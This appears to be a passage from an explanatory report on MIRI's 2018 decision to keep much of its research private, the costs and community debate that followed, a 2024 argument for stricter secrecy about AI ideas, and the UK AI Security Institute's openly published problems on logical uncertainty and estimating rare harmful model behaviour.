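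Another reason was the effect of caution on the researchers' thinking. Soares reported that many of them, including him, flinched away from new ideas if they hadn't yet considered whether those ideas might help people build more capable AI. Researchers said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. With the new policy, they could have an idea and discuss it with colleagues, and worry about its safety only if they wanted to release it.

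This is plausible, but the only evidence is the researchers' own reports. The problem also comes from combining open research with worry about its consequences. If the worry was mostly unfounded, researchers could have removed the problem by worrying less. Soares would reply that they couldn't know it was unfounded without checking, and that postponing the check helped even when a fear turned out to be silly.

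### What stayed private

The policy applied to MIRI's research in general, not to logical uncertainty in particular. MIRI was most secretive about a newer programme that involved building software. One aim was to find an alternative that would be easier to understand and direct than the usual methods of training neural networks. Soares described the programme's themes but said MIRI wouldn't release the technical details any time soon.

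Some work on logical uncertainty continued to appear, so MIRI had evidently not decided that the whole subject was too dangerous to publish. MIRI's review of 2018 lists an analysis of how logical inductors behave in games and Eisenstat's prior that a troll can't manipulate. It also lists his solution, for logically uncertain agents, to a version of the tiling problem, the question of when an agent can trust its successors.

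In the 2018 announcement, Soares wrote that he had "stumbled across a solution" to the original version of the tiling problem while working on something else. He said a paper would be out soon, but qualified this with "or, at least, eventually" because he wasn't spending much time writing papers. In a review published the following year, MIRI still called the paper forthcoming.

Nothing he wrote suggests that the solution was dangerous. He seems to have considered writing it up a low priority. But other researchers can't check a proof, use it or tell which assumptions it needs until somebody publishes it. Demski and his colleagues were still working on related questions in 2025.

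### The costs of secrecy

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, judge their abilities and raise money, and it would get less feedback from people elsewhere. It would also have to work at keeping secrets. He thought the loss to outside researchers was real but not very worrying, because few of them seemed to get much from MIRI's work already. The longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to duplicate the work.

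Readers discussed these drawbacks on LessWrong in the comments on *On MIRI's new research directions*, posted by Rob Bensinger (2018). Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for outreach and for building a research field, but sensible for an organisation that cared only about making progress itself. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make later breakthroughs weren't yet researchers, and that a young person who might join MIRI in five years would probably start by reading its existing work. He suggested putting even rough notes online once MIRI understood an area well enough to be confident that it was safe.

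A commenter called TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects on the world, said it would be frustrating to duplicate what MIRI already knew. John Maxwell saw some value in separate efforts. He cited an account of NASA having three teams write the same software independently, because separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. Similarly, several groups working on AI safety might catch a flaw that one had missed. But he also wanted the groups to combine their best ideas, which they can't do if one group keeps its ideas private.

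David Manheim found the point about researchers' inhibitions familiar from biosecurity, where people who try to prevent deliberate outbreaks avoid discussing some of their work in public because it could give bad actors ideas. He agreed that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss is a real drawback. MIRI meant its policy to reduce that drawback, but a commenter in a later online discussion had heard that its confidentiality rules were paralysing for some people. This second-hand report doesn't show how common the problem was.

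Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first prominent organisation of its kind to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns.

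MIRI received just over $5.1 million in donations in 2018, 12% less than the year before. The fall is weak evidence that secrecy reduced donations, because a rise in cryptocurrency prices had made 2017 unusually good and MIRI announced the policy only in the last weeks of 2018.

MIRI's progress in research is also hard to judge because some of the work is private. Scott Garrabrant, who led its work on agent foundations, predicted how much progress it would make in 2018 in each of five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. The published work met his predictions in two areas and fell short in three. For example, he predicted a 3 for work on how agents represent the world they are part of, but gave the published results a 1. More of the research stayed private than he expected, so the scores aren't enough to tell whether it went badly. MIRI made no public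 predictions for 2019 because it didn't know what it would disclose.

Outsiders therefore had to take MIRI's word for how the private work was going. In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on the new programme "steady and significant", though much slower than it would have liked. At the end of 2020, it reported that the programme had made limited progress and that its research leaders were looking for more promising approaches. MIRI has since turned to education and communication. If the private work failed for reasons that would interest other researchers, they can learn little from it without the details. This loss is easy to overlook when comparing the risks and benefits of a successful result.

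### Publication norms now

Some people favour much stricter secrecy than MIRI's. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, argued that almost any idea about AI might do harm if it spread. Leake was head of research at Orthogonal, which works on agent foundations, so the advice covers Leake's own field.

Leake thinks it is much harder to build an aligned superintelligence than to build just any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more money, are working on the easier task. Leake concludes that researchers should ask whether publishing their work would help alignment more than capabilities, and that the answer will almost always be no.

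Leake also returns to the 2013 point about sign and size, arguing that a researcher who expects an idea to have a small but harmful impact should still keep it private, because the overall risk depends on many small effects. But in 2013 this was a reason to ask whether a particular result would help or harm. Leake's conclusion depends on the assumption that nearly every result would do harm.

Leake says that no infrastructure exists for sharing such work privately, and suggests that researchers keep their ideas to themselves, or stop thinking about AI if they find that too difficult. Leake admits that this would make alignment harder to solve, but considers it better than the present situation.

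Several commenters disagreed. One said that a civilisation's best people can't do their best thinking under paranoid secrecy, and asked where the line should be and whether Alan Turing should not have published. Another argued that ideas which greatly improve AI are much harder to find than Leake supposes, because most ideas in the field are worthless and it usually takes strong experimental evidence to know which are correct. A third added that researchers who are too frightened to test their ideas may continue to overrate them.

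Any policy that relies on people judging the danger of their own work has a serious problem. If secrecy keeps them from finding out that an idea is useless, they will go on thinking it is dangerous and keeping it secret. MIRI's policy had less of this problem than Leake's, because MIRI's researchers could still test ideas and discuss them with one another.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, takes the opposite approach. Its Alignment Project publishes lists of open problems, and AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* includes a question about which mathematical frameworks could support sound reasoning "under logical uncertainty and logical non-omniscience". The question has no warning attached about publishing the answers.

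AISI gives a safety reason for this work. Current AI models reason in ordinary language, which is ambiguous and can hide gaps in an argument. If a model instead expressed its reasoning partly in a formal language and tracked its confidence in each claim, people or other programs could check the reasoning more easily. Soares and Fallenstein wanted something close to this from a theory of logical uncertainty in 2014, although AISI wants to apply it to systems that resemble today's.

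Another problem on the list involves logical uncertainty, though the list doesn't use the term. Researchers want to estimate the chance that a trained model does something harmful, even if that chance is tiny, given an exact description of the inputs it will receive. If the chance is one in a billion, a million random tests have about a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. The model and the description of its inputs determine the answer, so the uncertainty is about a calculation nobody can carry out in full. A good method would help a careful developer find rare but catastrophic behaviour, and it would also help a developer who only wanted a more reliable product. AISI invites people to work on the problem in the open.
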